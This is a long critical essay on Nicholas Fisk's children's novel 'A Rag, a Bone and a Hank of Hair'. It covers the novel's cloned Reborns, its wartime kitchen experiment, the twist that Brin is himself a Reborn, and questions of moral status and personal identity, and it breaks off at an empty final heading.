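# Nicholas Fisk's "A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair" and its manufactured people, the Reborns

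## The novel, its author and its future world

*A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair* is a short science fiction novel for children by the British writer Nicholas Fisk. Kestrel Books, an imprint of Penguin, published it in 1980. It is set about two centuries in the future, when births have become rare and the government has begun to make up the shortfall with manufactured people, whom Fisk calls Reborns. Each Reborn is a biological copy of someone who has died, made from that person's genetic material. The main character is Brin Tuptal, a gifted and conceited boy of twelve. The rulers send him to observe three Reborns in a replica of a 1940 London kitchen, where the Reborns live through a staged wartime day that they believe is real.

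The word "Reborn" implies that a dead person has come back. Hachette's page for the novel, *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair*, uses the word "cloning", and in biology a clone is only an organism with the same genes as another. Identical twins fit that description, yet they are separate people. Brin's own definition, early in the novel, is "New people made out of old people", which suggests a new person with the same genes but does not quite rule out the return of a dead one.

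### Fisk and the one thumping lie

Nicholas Fisk was the pen name of David Higginbottom (1923–2016), who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Fisk, Nicholas*, wrote exclusively for children. He spent part of his teens in Soho, in central London, during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941. In the evenings he played in jazz bands, as Clive Barnes recounts in *Obituary* (2016). His memoir of those years, *Pig Ignorant*, includes an episode, retold in The Hindsight Hut's *Author Profile*, in which he helps a shell-shocked girl whose parents have died in an air raid. The staged day in the novel falls in November 1940, the month after Fisk's seventeenth birthday, so his imaginary rulers are trying to reconstruct a period he remembered.

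Fisk disliked the term "science fiction", which he called a "miserable description", and thought the word "if" came closer to what he did. His working rule was that "the plot can have one thumping lie, but only one". He wrote this in a 1975 essay, catalogued by Simmons University as "One thumping lie only", in *The Thorny Paradise*, a collection by writers on writing for children. The Hindsight Hut adds a second condition, taken from the critic Dennis Hamley, that whatever follows from the lie must feel credible to the reader. In *Grinny* (1973), probably Fisk's best-known book, the lie is an alien in the shape of an elderly great-aunt, who moves into an ordinary household with ordinary family tensions.

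In *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair* the lie is presumably that a government can turn human remains into living, talking people. Wyrd Britain's *A Rag, A Bone and A Hank of Hair* (2015) objects, good-humouredly, that Fisk never explains how the process works. By Fisk's rule he doesn't have to, since that is the one thing he asks the reader to grant. Rosemary Standeven, in a review on Goodreads' *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair*, makes an objection that is harder to answer. She finds the cloning believable enough, but she can't accept that a society with so much science would shut its new people up in a wartime setting and experiment on them when it could let them grow up normally. Her complaint is about what follows from the lie, which Fisk's rule doesn't excuse. Whether he has an answer depends on how plausible the rulers' motives are.

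Fisk's view of his audience also shaped the book. He described childhood as humanity's most "agile, adventurous, generous and receptive stage" and believed that modern children wanted faster stories with less description, though he didn't think they needed simpler ones. "Insist they keep pace with you, the writer", he advised, in a line that Barnes quotes. The novel is about 120 pages long, has no chapters and leaves a good deal unexplained. On Goodreads, the novelist W. R. Gingell praises Fisk for never condescending to his audience, while another reader, Annie, found the book "quite elusive" and felt from the start that she was missing something.

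### Editions and the title

Kestrel published the novel in 1980 as a 126-page hardback costing £3.95, according to Author Wars' online bibliography, *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair*. Crown published it in New York in 1982. Oxford University Press reissued it in 1999 in its Children's Modern Classics series and later in a smaller mass-market paperback. Orion, a Hachette imprint, released the e-book on 30 November 2023.

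Kestrel first published the novel in 1980. Open Library's catalogue entry, *A rag, a bone, and a hank of hair*, gives that year for the Kestrel edition, and the Oxford edition's copyright page credits Kestrel with first publication in 1980. Barnes and Fisk's biography on Goodreads both date the novel to 1982, probably because they used the date of the American edition. Author Wars records that Crown's copyright page reads "Published in the United States in 1982".

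Oxford reissued the novel after the birth in 1996 of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In its publicity text, reproduced in Toppsta's *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair*, Oxford accordingly calls cloning "topical" and the novel "extraordinarily prophetic", and advertises a twist near the end.

The novel's title comes from Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Vampire". Kipling wrote it to accompany a painting by his cousin Philip Burne-Jones, and it first appeared in the catalogue of a London exhibition in April 1897, as John Radcliffe explains in his notes to *The Vampire* (2020) for the Kipling Society. In the poem, a fool makes his prayer "To a rag and a bone and a hank of hair". A hank is a coil, and the line is an unkind description of a woman as clothes, skeleton and hair. The onlookers who speak the poem call her "the woman who did not care", while the fool calls her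 his lady fair.

Kipling's speakers do more than call the woman heartless. They complain that she did not know what the fool was giving up for her, and they have since decided that "she never could know". They are hardly neutral, since the refrain "Even as you and I!" puts them among the fools. The Reader's *Featured Poem*, a short commentary on the verses, suggests that the woman may not be to blame at all, because she never asked for anyone's worship.

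Fisk makes the insult literal. Alex Foster, in *Did anyone else read Nicholas Fisk?*, remembers the novel's family as people resurrected from remains in a graveyard, and a bone and some hair are plausible raw materials for them. The poem pairs its list of scraps with the claim that the woman has no understanding. Anyone looking at a Reborn could be tempted to judge what she can know or feel by what she is made of. The title can also work against Brin, who is sent to observe the Reborns. Perhaps he will be the fool, who sees a person where calmer observers see reconstituted remains. In both readings, the phrase describes a disagreement between observers.

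### A world short of children

Reviewers disagree about the disaster behind this future. Wyrd Britain describes a society that has emerged from a nuclear war, while The Bookish's *A Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair* (2007) describes a nuclear accident. The novel supports The Bookish. In the opening scene, which BingeBooks' *a rag a bone and a hank of hair* reprints, Brin traces the fall in births to a leak at "the Euronuclear power plant" in the previous century. At first many people who wanted children could not have them. Then the damage "proved worse than anyone thought" and turned out to affect the whole world. Wyrd Britain calls the population sterile, but Brin's account begins with a decline that left some children in the world and made them precious.

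The century is harder to establish. Brin dates the accident only to "the last century", which doesn't help unless we know his own. Hachette places the story at the end of the twenty-second century, and The Bookish also gives the twenty-second. Open Library's summary of the American edition gives the twenty-third, as does Wyrd Britain, but Wyrd Britain's opening lines follow the wording of that summary so closely that it hardly counts as a separate source. The end of the twenty-second century seems more likely, though little in the plot depends on it.

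The social effects of the shortage matter far more. Because children are scarce, the state looks after them with great care. The Bookish describes group homes designed to maximise their well-being. Brin remembers "Babyland", where the state cared for him gently, and then "Primary", with its finger-painting and its lessons in the "Wonder of Living". Nobody spoke a cross word to him. Now he studies with the Teens, an older year group, and takes adults' deference for granted.

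Fisk shows the other side of the arrangement in the novel's first paragraph. An elderly Chancellor with faded decorations on his tunic hurries Brin along a corridor, out of breath and anxious not to be late. The narration, which stays close to Brin's thoughts, calls the Chancellor "too old to matter now" and Brin "young enough to matter". A few lines later the Chancellor is "old and useless" and Brin is "young and priceless". Brin has absorbed the idea that people's worth depends on their rarity, and has no reason to question it because it flatters him. The same idea bodes badly for Reborns, who need never be rare if the state can manufacture them whenever it has the materials.

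Some old people do hold power. The Seniors of the Western Elect, nine men and women in white robes, rule "one third and more of the planet Earth" from a horseshoe-shaped desk under a glass dome. (Wyrd Britain calls them Elders, but Fisk's word is Seniors.) Each runs a department, such as internal social affairs or food production, which covers farming, fisheries and the climate. The government controls the weather, so when Brin looks up at a blue sky on a Tuesday, he knows that it will not rain until Thursday.

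This society also controls how people behave. When a discussion threatens to become a quarrel, Westerners make a Sign of Politeness, touching their fingers to the head and then to the heart, and the other person is supposed to return it. Wyrd Britain also reports a more intrusive device, the "sleepers", which sit in the back of every citizen's head and moderate behaviour. No other reviewer mentions them. If the report is accurate, the state has adjusted the reactions of the people who are about to judge whether Reborns are fit for society. The sleepers evidently leave some feeling intact, because Brin is shocked, sulky or close to fright for much of his first scene.

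### Brin before the Seniors

That scene is an interview, and it goes badly for Brin almost at once. He sits down without asking permission, says he is cleverer than most people and gives his IQ as 180, adding that it might be higher on other scales. "Probably I'm a genius", he says. He thinks he hears the Senior Elect, who presides, mutter "Probably not", but decides he must have misheard, because old people are not rude to young people. Soon afterwards the Senior Elect seems to call him a "swell-headed little ape", which Brin also believes is impossible.

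The joke depends on the narration. Fisk reports what Brin hears and then Brin's reason for not believing it, and the reader can see that the reason is bad. Brin is clever, but his certainty rests on what he was raised to believe about his place in the world, and he would rather doubt his ears than that belief. The Bookish describes him as neither surprised nor overawed by the Council. This is true when he walks in, but within a few minutes his voice has risen too high and he is stammering through a definition of politics.

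The Seniors are deliberately rude to Brin. They interrupt him, yawn at him and fire questions at him without warning. When the Senior Elect demands to know what Reborns are, Brin is appalled, because the subject is forbidden, although young citizens have heard rumours. He says they are manufactured people, new ones made out of old ones, but has to admit he doesn't know how it is done when the Senior Elect asks. He finally loses his temper, tells the rulers of the western world that they are "rude and stupid" and says he would like to go, at which the Senior Elect rubs his hands and replies, "That's better!"

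One of the women on the Council explains that they had to test Brin to find out whether he was right for a job. She doesn't say what they were testing for, but it can hardly be knowledge, since his recitations bored them and the first thing to please the Senior Elect is his defiance. The Seniors apparently want someone who will hold his ground when the people around him stop behaving as he expects, which is an odd quality for such an orderly state to look for. The interview also makes Brin an experimental subject before he has observed anyone else, since the Seniors provoke, watch and assess him without his knowing why.

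Standeven, on Goodreads, calls the Brin of the early pages an arrogant, know-it-all, spoilt child. Wyrd Britain finds that the novel keeps its readers at a distance, and suggests that Fisk may have intended this so that they share Brin's remoteness from everyone around him. That seems reasonable, because readers are about to meet the Reborns only from the point of view of a boy who has just dismissed an old man as useless, and whose society regards the Reborns as manufactured goods.

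Brin's job is to observe a group of three Reborns and mix with them. According to The Bookish, they are Brian and Mavis, who are brother and sister, and Mrs Mossop, their housekeeper. Trin, another reader on Goodreads, says the Seniors want to know whether people like these could ever fit into the peaceful world outside. Brin gets a cover story that includes an invented uncle who flies fighter planes, then joins the Reborns in the kitchen.

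## How the Reborns are made and tested, and the signs that they think

In Fisk's novel, Brin works out for himself how someone might make a Reborn. He tells the Seniors that every part of a living thing contains the recipe for the whole, so a scrap of bone would be enough to make a dog. He guesses that you would put bits of tissue and bone into a machine he calls a Genetic Recoder, move the result to "a sort of soup" and add some electricity. This would produce "A new human just the same as the old one". One of the Seniors corrects only his tense, because they have already done it, though "very, very few" Reborns exist so far.

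This explains more than Wyrd Britain gives Fisk credit for, but it covers only the body. A genetic recipe might account for a boy's build and hair colour, but not for his memory of songs he heard on the wireless in 1940, and the Reborns sing and quote from the wireless all day. Wyrd Britain says the rulers copy the dead with their memories and personalities intact. Madi, the young woman who designed the replica kitchen, says "We programmed them", which sounds more like writing memories than recovering them. But she also admits that she had nothing to do with "the people side" of the work, so she may not know.

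The Reborns' bodies are puzzling in the same way. One has metal fillings and another has false teeth, but a body newly grown from genes would have neither. Perhaps the process copies more than genes, or perhaps somebody added the dentistry afterwards. Madi's team does similar work on the furniture and other props, which they "antique" to look used, down to the stains in the bottom of a coffee percolator. Madi even calls the hearthrug "a Reborn", because they regrew it from an old tuft of cotton and wool.

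Everyone on the Council accepts that the Reborns are human. When Brin asks whether they behave like real human beings, he is told that they "are real human beings", not robots or androids. But the Seniors doubt whether they are a useful kind of human being.

### Why the dead of 1940

Brin's first idea is to make Reborns from people who have died recently. Tello, the Senior in charge of the experiment, tells him to think again, and Brin sees the problem. The nuclear accident has left people of his time unable to reproduce, and copies of them would be infertile too. The state would have to keep manufacturing people and would be, in Brin's words, "stuck with Reborns for the whole future of mankind". Tissue from before the accident should produce Reborns who can have children in the ordinary way. The Seniors are therefore looking for the founders of a population, which is presumably why Brin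 wonders "whether the breed is good enough".

Any year before the accident would fit that argument. Tello prefers 1940 because of the war. There was a blackout after dark, the buses stopped early and cinemas turned away children who came without an adult, so people expected to stay at home. Children of 1960 or 1980, he says, expected freedoms and possessions, and would soon have grown impatient with life on a small set. The Seniors could condition the impatience out of them, but Tello is against it: "Too much conditioning tampers with the natural being we want to observe."

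The Reborns have had some conditioning. When Brin asks whether the children will want to go into the other rooms of the house, Madi says flatly that they won't, because the makers conditioned them to accept what is there. If the children were contented in the kitchen, the Seniors would therefore learn very little about people from 1940, since the conditioning could account for all of that contentment. They would learn much more from a discontented child, because nobody conditioned the Reborns to be discontented.

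Tello explains the experiment kindly. He wants to know what the Reborns do in surroundings that suit them, so that the Seniors can later bring them "up to date" and find them a place, "if there is a place for them". After that, the Seniors may try mixing Reborns of different races and periods. Madi is blunter. She quotes the proverb about silk purses and sows' ears and says, "We've got to know which." Neither she nor Tello tells Brin what will happen to the Reborns if they turn out to be sows' ears.

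### The kitchen and the repeated day

The scenario consists of the kitchen, larder and scullery of an old house in West London, with an outside lavatory, a glimpse of garden through the window and no upstairs. The Bookish explains that the kitchen was the only part the makers could recreate faithfully, and Madi rolls her eyes at how much trouble even that took. She has filled it with flypapers, jelly moulds, custard powder and mousetraps, and she drills Brin on all of it until he can explain the difference between coal and coke. The dresser swings outwards like a door, and Madi watches and listens from behind it while Brin is with the Reborns.

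Brin's cover story is that he comes from the Bahamas, which are British but far enough away to excuse any strangeness, and is staying until his uncle arrives. The uncle is at first a Royal Air Force scientist, a job that might explain a clever nephew and is vague enough to discourage questions. The Bookish and Wyrd Britain both describe him as a fighter pilot. Wyrd Britain also says that Brin's stories about him become increasingly elaborate, so Brin may well have made him a pilot in a later version.

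Mavis, who is nine, and Brian, who is eleven, come in as if from school. She has ink on her fingers and a hair slide that she hurriedly takes off when she sees Brin looking at it. Brian has dirty knees and a crooked tooth, and to Brin he seems "big, raw, and animal". "I'd forgotten about you!" Mavis says, so somebody has evidently led her to expect a guest. Mrs Mossop appears that evening, ironing and singing. She says of her duties, "I just do the ironing and oblige".

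According to The Bookish, the Reborns return to their boxes every evening and to the kitchen every day. SF Encyclopedia adds that the experimenters have drugged them into repeating the same false day. When Tello and Madi explain the arrangement to Brin, they mention only conditioning, not drugs. The Bookish says the Reborns have no "substantive memory", while Wyrd Britain says their memories are intact. These accounts could both be right, because the Reborns know their names, their manners and a great many songs from before the experiment, but are not supposed to remember yesterday in the kitchen.

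Standeven complains on Goodreads about the wartime setting and calls the novel's explanation for it "really feeble". The explanation, which Tello gives and The Bookish repeats, is that people dragged out of their graves into a strange century might be "terrified, angry, shocked, anything", and the observers would then be unable to understand them.

Tello's explanation is reasonable for a boy who remembers 1940. But a clone who started life as a baby would not miss 1940, and this society is exceptionally good at looking after babies. So the explanation depends on where the memories come from. If they come with the body whether anyone wants them or not, the scenario is a kindness of sorts. If the makers put them in, as Madi's word "programmed" suggests, the Seniors have created the problem that the scenario is meant to solve.

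Tello's wish to observe a "natural being" would give him a better argument. Clones who grew up in state nurseries, each with a sleeper in its head, would show only how the state shapes children. SF Encyclopedia says that Brin is there to gather data about "raw humans", so the Seniors need people whom their own society hasn't shaped, but they have conditioned the Reborns. On the science, then, Standeven seems right to me that the Seniors could have let the clones grow up normally. The arrangement is more believable as the choice of rulers who like to keep new people under watch, and Standeven herself calls the adults "horrible, amoral".

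### What the conditioning doesn't explain

The Bookish reports that Brin comes to see that the Reborns are "not as static as the Seniors believe". The Seniors accept that Reborns can change, since Tello says they chose young people for the first ones because the young can still learn. But they seem to assume that the Reborns will stay as they are until someone decides to change them, and that until then the day can start again each morning with the same people in it.

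Brin's first impression is worse. "They never say what they mean," he tells Madi after his first day. They hide behind catchphrases from the radio and gramophone records. Madi has made a list of these, including "Ain't it grand to be bloomin' well dead" and "Any rags, bottles or bones", which echoes the novel's title. She suggests that the children may be shy, but Brin suggests that they may have "nothing worth saying".

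How the children use their borrowed material is better evidence of thought than the catchphrases alone, because a shy child and an empty one could recite the same lines. There are only two bananas in the kitchen when they come in, and Mavis takes the first. Brian offers to split the other with Brin, then notices that he has made a joke about a banana split. The joke depends on the number of bananas and on a guest he has only just met. Mavis then imitates his laugh to make fun of him, which annoys him. A programmer could perhaps have given him the pun in advance, along with a taste for puns, but Brian still has to recognise the moment for it, and Mavis has to know what will irritate her brother.

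Mrs Mossop says even less than the children do. When Brin tells her about his life in the Bahamas, she answers "Fancy that" and "Well I never" without really listening. When the cat jumps onto her clean ironing, she threatens it with the hot iron and calls it "Imp of Satan", but while scolding it she starts a new pile so that it can stay where it is. Despite her words, this looks like affection. The makers might have copied the habit from the dead woman or written it for the new one, but most people's kindness to their cats is also a habit, and we don't usually take that as a sign that they feel nothing.

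The later evidence is stronger because it comes from changes over many days. Wyrd Britain says it becomes clear that the Reborns are growing bored with the scenario, which is odd if each day is new to them. Some of the boredom may come from the room, which would bore any child within a day. But if the boredom increases from one day to the next, the Reborns must be keeping some trace of the earlier days after a night in the boxes.

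The trace needn't be a memory in the full sense, because a person can learn from an experience and behave differently without being able to recall it. Boredom of this kind shows at least some learning, even if Mavis has no idea why the kitchen feels stale. The conditioning, or the drug if there is one, may be wearing off, which would explain why it no longer holds the children back but not what it was holding them back from.

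Brian's case is clearer because he wants something in particular. The Bookish reports that he becomes impatient to go outside and is "less and less willing to be distracted" by Brin's stories about his uncle. Tello picked 1940 to avoid this impatience, and Madi was sure that the children would accept the rooms they had, but Brian proves them both wrong.

In one sense, Brian's wish to go out could still be part of his programming. If the makers copied the character of a real eleven-year-old, they may have copied a boy who hated being indoors. That doesn't help the Seniors much, because a wish that comes from his character is still a wish, and he holds to it against the conditioning. The change in how he treats the stories is harder to explain by his original character. The stories used to distract him and now they don't, so he seems to have learned something about the distraction.

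The Reborns' reactions to Brin's uncle stories may be a sign of imagination. In Wyrd Britain's account, they hint at "strange, vivid thoughts" about his increasingly elaborate tales. The makers could have given them knowledge of Spitfires, since any child of 1940 would have known about those, but they can't have supplied thoughts about the uncle in advance if Brin kept adding to him as he went along. To have vivid thoughts about him, the Reborns must build on what Brin tells them, and of all the signs this seems to me the hardest to explain as programming. The stories also spoil the experiment, because Brin went in to find out what Reborns are like when they live "life their own way" and has become the main source of novelty in their lives.

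None of this quite proves that the Reborns feel anything. Fisk tells the story from Brin's side, so readers see Brian scowl but never learn directly what scowling is like for him. They know every character except Brin this way, yet they don't doubt that Tello, for example, has feelings. The Seniors also can't dismiss the Reborns because someone has interfered with their minds, since every citizen has a sleeper from birth, which by Brin's own account "monitors and feeds the mind". Brin reflects that the Reborns are "merely conditioned", so by that standard they have had less done to them than he has.

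### From observer to friend

Brin takes about half an hour to start enjoying himself in the kitchen. He despairs when Mavis switches on the light and shows him how ugly it all is. Then Brian proposes soldier's toast, buttered bread scorched over the coals and spread with Marmite, and Brin eats three slices.

Afterwards Brin has to report to Madi, who wears a "squeaker", a recorder the size of a brooch. He chooses his words carefully because he knows that the Seniors will study them. Madi asks leading questions about whether the Reborns are as intelligent as he is, whether they are coarse and then, softly, whether he isn't afraid of violence. He hasn't been until then, but now he remembers that they have no sleepers and belong to a time of wars, "Nearly three centuries ago" (which makes the twenty-third century a more likely date for the story than the twenty-second). Within a minute or so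 he is shouting that she has put him among people who could turn out to be "wild beasts".

Brin's fear rests on a belief that sleepers have ended violence, which he already has reason to doubt. Maisie, who guards the door to the scenario for the Seniors, is the only person so far who has come near to hurting him. She wears a weapon that burns people, and Tello has cheerfully told him that she would have left him "smoking on the floor" if they hadn't moved away.

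But he doesn't accept Madi's suggestions uncritically. When she asks what could be coarser than soldier's toast, he answers that a thing can be coarse without being bad, and then, unusually for him, that he doesn't know. That evening he watches Mrs Mossop iron and wishes she would tell him about "her life, her feelings and likes and dislikes". A few hours earlier he had wondered whether the Reborns had anything to say, but now he assumes that she does and is sorry that she keeps it to herself. He has little new evidence for this, but he has spent a while in a warm room with her, and looking at her reminds him of looking at a tree, something "he felt he had always known".

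Brin spends far more time with the Reborns than any Senior does, and the changes in Brian are of a kind that only someone who was there every day would be likely to notice. A reader could object that Brin, who grew up in state institutions, has found something like a family and sees minds in the Reborns because he wants company, and there may be some truth in that. But the Seniors can't complain that he has lost his distance, because Tello called him "the host" and told him to live with the Reborns and share their lives.

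According to the publisher's description on Toppsta, Brin at first fears and dislikes the Reborns, gradually becomes their friend and in the end tries to save them. Wyrd Britain adds that the rulers' increasingly callous tests disgust him. Standeven thinks Brin ends as a humane person who cares more about other people's welfare than his own, while Wyrd Britain grants that he becomes warmer but still finds him "quite unlikeable".

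His friendship with the Reborns is dishonest from the start, because he knows that the day is false and that the boxes are waiting. The more they like his uncle, the more he deceives them. The Bookish reports that the uncle then appears, "and everything in the 1940's house changes".

Neither The Bookish nor Wyrd Britain explains where he comes from. If the Seniors have sent an actor, his arrival is another callous test and is evidence about them. If he has somehow come out of the stories and the Reborns' vivid thoughts about them, then the Reborns' imagination can do something that no one in Brin's world has allowed for. Fisk would then be asking readers to accept much more than cloning, despite his rule that a plot may have only one thumping lie. Either way, his arrival is poor evidence that the Reborns have ordinary minds, and Brian's wish to go outside is much better evidence. But his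 arrival does end the repeated day, and with it the Seniors' control over what happens in the kitchen.

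## Brin's discovery, the ending and the Reborns' claim to rights

The uncle's arrival ends the repeated day, and sometime in the last part of the novel the Seniors abandon the kitchen. According to the bookseller World of Books, Brin tries to save the Reborns when the government decides to "terminate the experiment". The decision must put the Reborns themselves in danger, since they wouldn't need saving if the Seniors only meant to dismantle the set.

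Fisk hints at this early in the novel, when Tello explains the project and mentions that they have had "failures and successes" with Reborns. Brin says "So?" and scratches his armpit. He doesn't ask what happened to the failures, and Tello doesn't tell him.

Brin has to defy the Seniors to save the Reborns, which he couldn't do on his first day. When he learned he would live with them, he knocked over his chair, said he was going home and refused to do his duty. Tello, still smiling, told him, "You'll do as you're told, boy," and waited until Brin muttered, "Yes, sir". Brin objected then because he wanted to get back to his friends and his studies. By the end he takes a much bigger risk for two children and a housekeeper whom he once suspected of having nothing worth saying.

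### The discovery

Most people who write about the novel mention a twist without giving it away. In Oxford's publicity text, on TheBookSeekers' *Rag, a Bone and a Hank of Hair* page, Brin gradually becomes aware of a "horrible underlying secret" before a twist "turns the book on its head". Only one reader reveals the secret, in a December 2009 Goodreads review marked as containing spoilers. According to that review, Brin is himself a Reborn, living out a scenario with other Reborns, and does not find out until the end.

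One anonymous reader is weak evidence for the most important fact in the plot. The same reader says that people in Brin's society cannot feel pain, which no other reviewer reports. But several details in the novel's opening make more sense if the reader is right. When the guard Maisie demands Brin's handprint, Tello answers that he has none because "he's just a … a boy", with a pause before the last two words. Later he tells Brin that the first Reborns were people "of your age or younger", and almost at once adds "So you're it!" Brin takes this to mean that he is the host. Brin also feels he has always known Mrs Mossop, a stranger from another century.

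Together, these details look like preparation for this twist, and the 2009 reader is probably right. Each does have an innocent explanation, though. Tello, for example, may only be looking for a polite way to say that Brin has no security clearance.

The discovery would also be cruel because Brin distinguishes Reborns from real people and counts himself among the real ones. He tells Tello that Reborns are needed because "the real people, 'proper' people" can no longer reproduce. His childhood in Babyland and Primary and the sleeper in his skull seem to him to prove that he is a proper person.

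The Seniors may have made Brin as a baby and raised him in the state nurseries. Standeven, on Goodreads, thinks they should have raised all their clones this way, and with Brin it would have produced a healthy boy who fitted into society rather too comfortably. The Seniors would then hardly have needed a wartime kitchen to find out whether a Reborn could live in their world. They might still have wanted to compare a Reborn who has a sleeper with three who don't, and Madi keeps asking Brin how he differs from the others. Alternatively, the Seniors may have given Brin his memories of Babyland when they made him, in which case those memories are no better evidence of his past than Mavis's are of her school.

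Either way, Brin is as much a subject of the experiment as the others. The Seniors say they will not mix Reborns of different periods until later, but they already began doing so when they put Brin in the kitchen.

### The final scenes

SF Encyclopedia gives the bleakest account of what happens next, reporting that the family and Brin all die at the hands of "the masters of the terrible world of World War Two". The phrase is puzzling, because the Seniors rule the future, not the 1940s. Presumably it means the people who run the staged war, although it could also suggest that the staged war becomes real enough to kill. The report carries some weight because the entry is initialled by the critics John Clute and David Langford, and Clute had reviewed the novel in 1981.

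Wyrd Britain calls the ending "very ambiguous" and says the world of the scenario "changes catastrophically". The reviewer was left sad and confused, but also with some hope, as "visions and a resounding command" echo around a barren land. Fisk's Goodreads biography is more positive, calling the novel optimistic in its message about "the triumph of the human spirit".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. SF Encyclopedia reports an event, while Wyrd Britain mostly describes a mood, and characters who have died can still appear in a vision or leave a command behind. The reviewer on The Bookish, who compares the novel with *Grinny*, calls the danger in this one "more occult", which would suit such an ending. Brin and the Reborns probably die, and something of them seems to remain afterwards.

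The Seniors may not get away with it. Chie, another reader on Goodreads, sided with the "good guys" at first, but was so taken aback by what they "dish out" to the bad guys that it was no longer clear whom to feel sorry for. If the good guys are the Reborns and Brin, the victims do something terrible in return. That would fit the catastrophe and the barren land. It would also make the hopeful reading harder to accept without reservations, because the victims could triumph in spirit and still take a revenge that readers find hard to forgive.

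### What follows from Brin's origin

The twist that Brin is a Reborn provides an argument about moral status. A being has moral status if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. The state has treated Brin as a person all his life, so being a Reborn cannot by itself rule out having a mind or moral status.

This argument doesn't quite work as it stands, because people can treat something as a person and be mistaken. A child may treat a doll that way. The Seniors may not even have been sincere. If they knew what Brin was, the care he received and the "sir" from the clerk in the records office could have been part of the scenario, and the Seniors would have been looking after an experimental subject.

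Readers have a better reason to believe that Brin has a mind, since Fisk has shown them Brin's thoughts and feelings, including his vanity, his fright in front of the Seniors and his pleasure in soldier's toast. After a hundred pages of this, they are unlikely to decide that he has no mind when they learn where he came from. If its first premise is that Brin has a mind, the argument is sound, at least within the story, because a single Reborn with a mind refutes the claim that no Reborn has one.

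The argument doesn't establish that every Reborn has a mind. Someone could accept it for Brin and still doubt that Mrs Mossop has a mind, because Brin has a sleeper and she has only her conditioning. But Madi says sleepers were invented in 2040, so if a mind required a sleeper, no one who lived before then would have had a mind. The case for Brian, Mavis and Mrs Mossop still has to rest mainly on how they behave, such as Brian's growing wish to go outside. Brin's case shows that this evidence can't be discounted merely because they are Reborns.

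The Seniors never use that excuse themselves, since they accept that Reborns are human. The twist mainly undermines the assumption, held by Brin and perhaps by the reader, that proper people have a different origin from Reborns. It doesn't contradict anything the Seniors have said, but it does make their conduct harder to defend. If they valued Brin for his own sake, Mavis's origin can't justify valuing her less, because his is the same. If they valued him only for his usefulness, being "priceless" protected him much less than he thought.

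### The wrongs and the Seniors' defence

If the Reborns have moral status, the Seniors wrong them in several ways, some much easier to excuse than others. The deception is meant to spare the Reborns a shock, which might justify a few days of pretence while somebody prepared them for the truth. But Tello plans to keep them in 1940 until the Seniors have "learned all we need to learn", and he sets no limit on how long that may take.

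The conditioning makes the confinement worse because it tampers with the Reborns' ability to object to it. Even if they didn't want to leave, they would have no less to complain of, because the people who confined them also removed that wish, or tried to.

Nobody asks the Reborns whether they want to take part in an experiment, and nobody could without giving the secret away. The Seniors can't say that they would have asked if they could, because they overrode Brin, who could understand the question and said no. Madi told him, "We've all got a duty." A duty to help humanity survive might bind Brin, who had lived on humanity's care for twelve years (or believed he had). It is much less clear why it should bind Mavis, who owes that society nothing and does not know it exists.

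The Seniors argue that humanity's survival is at stake, and this defence deserves to be taken seriously. The population is falling worldwide, and people have begun to make jokes with the punchline "Robots Rule!" about the machines that will be left when everyone has gone. Reborns made from tissue older than the accident might be able to have children. Taking away a few people's freedom for a few months may seem minor compared with the end of the species, and many people who dislike the experiment would probably accept some version of it if there were no other way.

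But it seems the Seniors could have raised Reborns openly and kindly. If Brin grew up from a cloned baby, they already knew this was possible, and his existence is evidence that the kitchen was unnecessary. Even if he didn't, they could have tried it.

If SF Encyclopedia is right about the killing, the defence doesn't justify it at all. Brian is eleven and Mavis is nine, and both come from tissue that the accident never touched. The Seniors say humanity needs children like them, and any child is precious in their world. A government that only wanted the species to survive would do almost anything to keep them alive. The Seniors must therefore want something else as well, and Madi comes close to saying what in her interview with Brin after his first day with the Reborns. When he suggests that the Reborns may be too different to come to terms with, she rephrases this as "Never use them?" The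 Seniors want new people who will suit the society they already rule, and would apparently rather have no new people than ones who don't suit it.

That society has a First Law against violence, which sleepers enforce. Brin relies on it when he calls the people of 1940 criminals, since "Only criminals wage war". If the Seniors kill four people, either their sleepers don't restrain them or they don't count the deaths of Reborns as violence.

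### Whether a Reborn is the dead person

Standeven, on Goodreads, mentions "a philosophical strand relating to the soul and memory" in the later part of the novel but doesn't describe it. It can be read as being about personal identity, the question of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. What follows is an interpretation, since none of the reviewers connects the novel with any philosopher.

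John Locke gave the best-known account of personal identity based on memory, in a chapter added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. In his view, a person goes back as far as his consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He imagines a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with the prince's memories. The resulting person is the prince, although the neighbours would all take him for the cobbler. Locke thinks the soul matters only because it brings the memories, so if a dead man's soul came back without them, he would not have returned.

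By this test Brian is the boy who died. He remembers that boy's school and songs, so his new body is no more of an obstacle than the cobbler's was. Brin remembers nothing of an earlier life, so he would be a new person with a dead stranger's genes.

The repeated day is a problem for the test. Suppose Brian on Tuesday remembers his life before the kitchen but nothing of Monday. By that test, Monday's Brian and Tuesday's Brian are each the same person as the boy who died but not the same person as each other, which is impossible. Thomas Reid raised a problem of this kind against Locke in 1785, using the example of an old general who has forgotten his boyhood. The usual fix is to count people as the same if a chain of memories links them, even if one doesn't directly remember being the other. Monday's Brian and Tuesday's Brian are then one person, because both are linked to the dead boy.

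The repaired test would also link two Brians made from the same bone to the dead boy, but they would be two people, and if one burnt his hand the other would not feel it. Bernard Williams made this objection in the 1950s with two men who both seem to remember being Guy Fawkes. If two Reborns with the dead boy's memories would be two new people, it is hard to see why one would be the dead boy just because the Seniors made only one. It seems better to say that a Reborn is someone new who has the dead person's memories, which is also the more natural reading of Brin's phrase "New people made out of old people".

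Brian is then mistaken about his own past. Locke saw that a mind might remember doing something that another had done, and he trusted God's goodness to prevent it. In the novel, the Seniors decide what Brian remembers, and they have let him believe in a mother he has never met.

The answer doesn't affect whether it is wrong to hurt Brian, who can suffer whoever he is, but it does affect what the Seniors would destroy by killing him. Another Brian made from the same remains would know the same songs, but he would never have made soldier's toast for Brin or grown tired of hearing about his uncle, and he would not be Brin's friend. The Seniors might overlook this and reason that they can always make another.

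### Critics and readers

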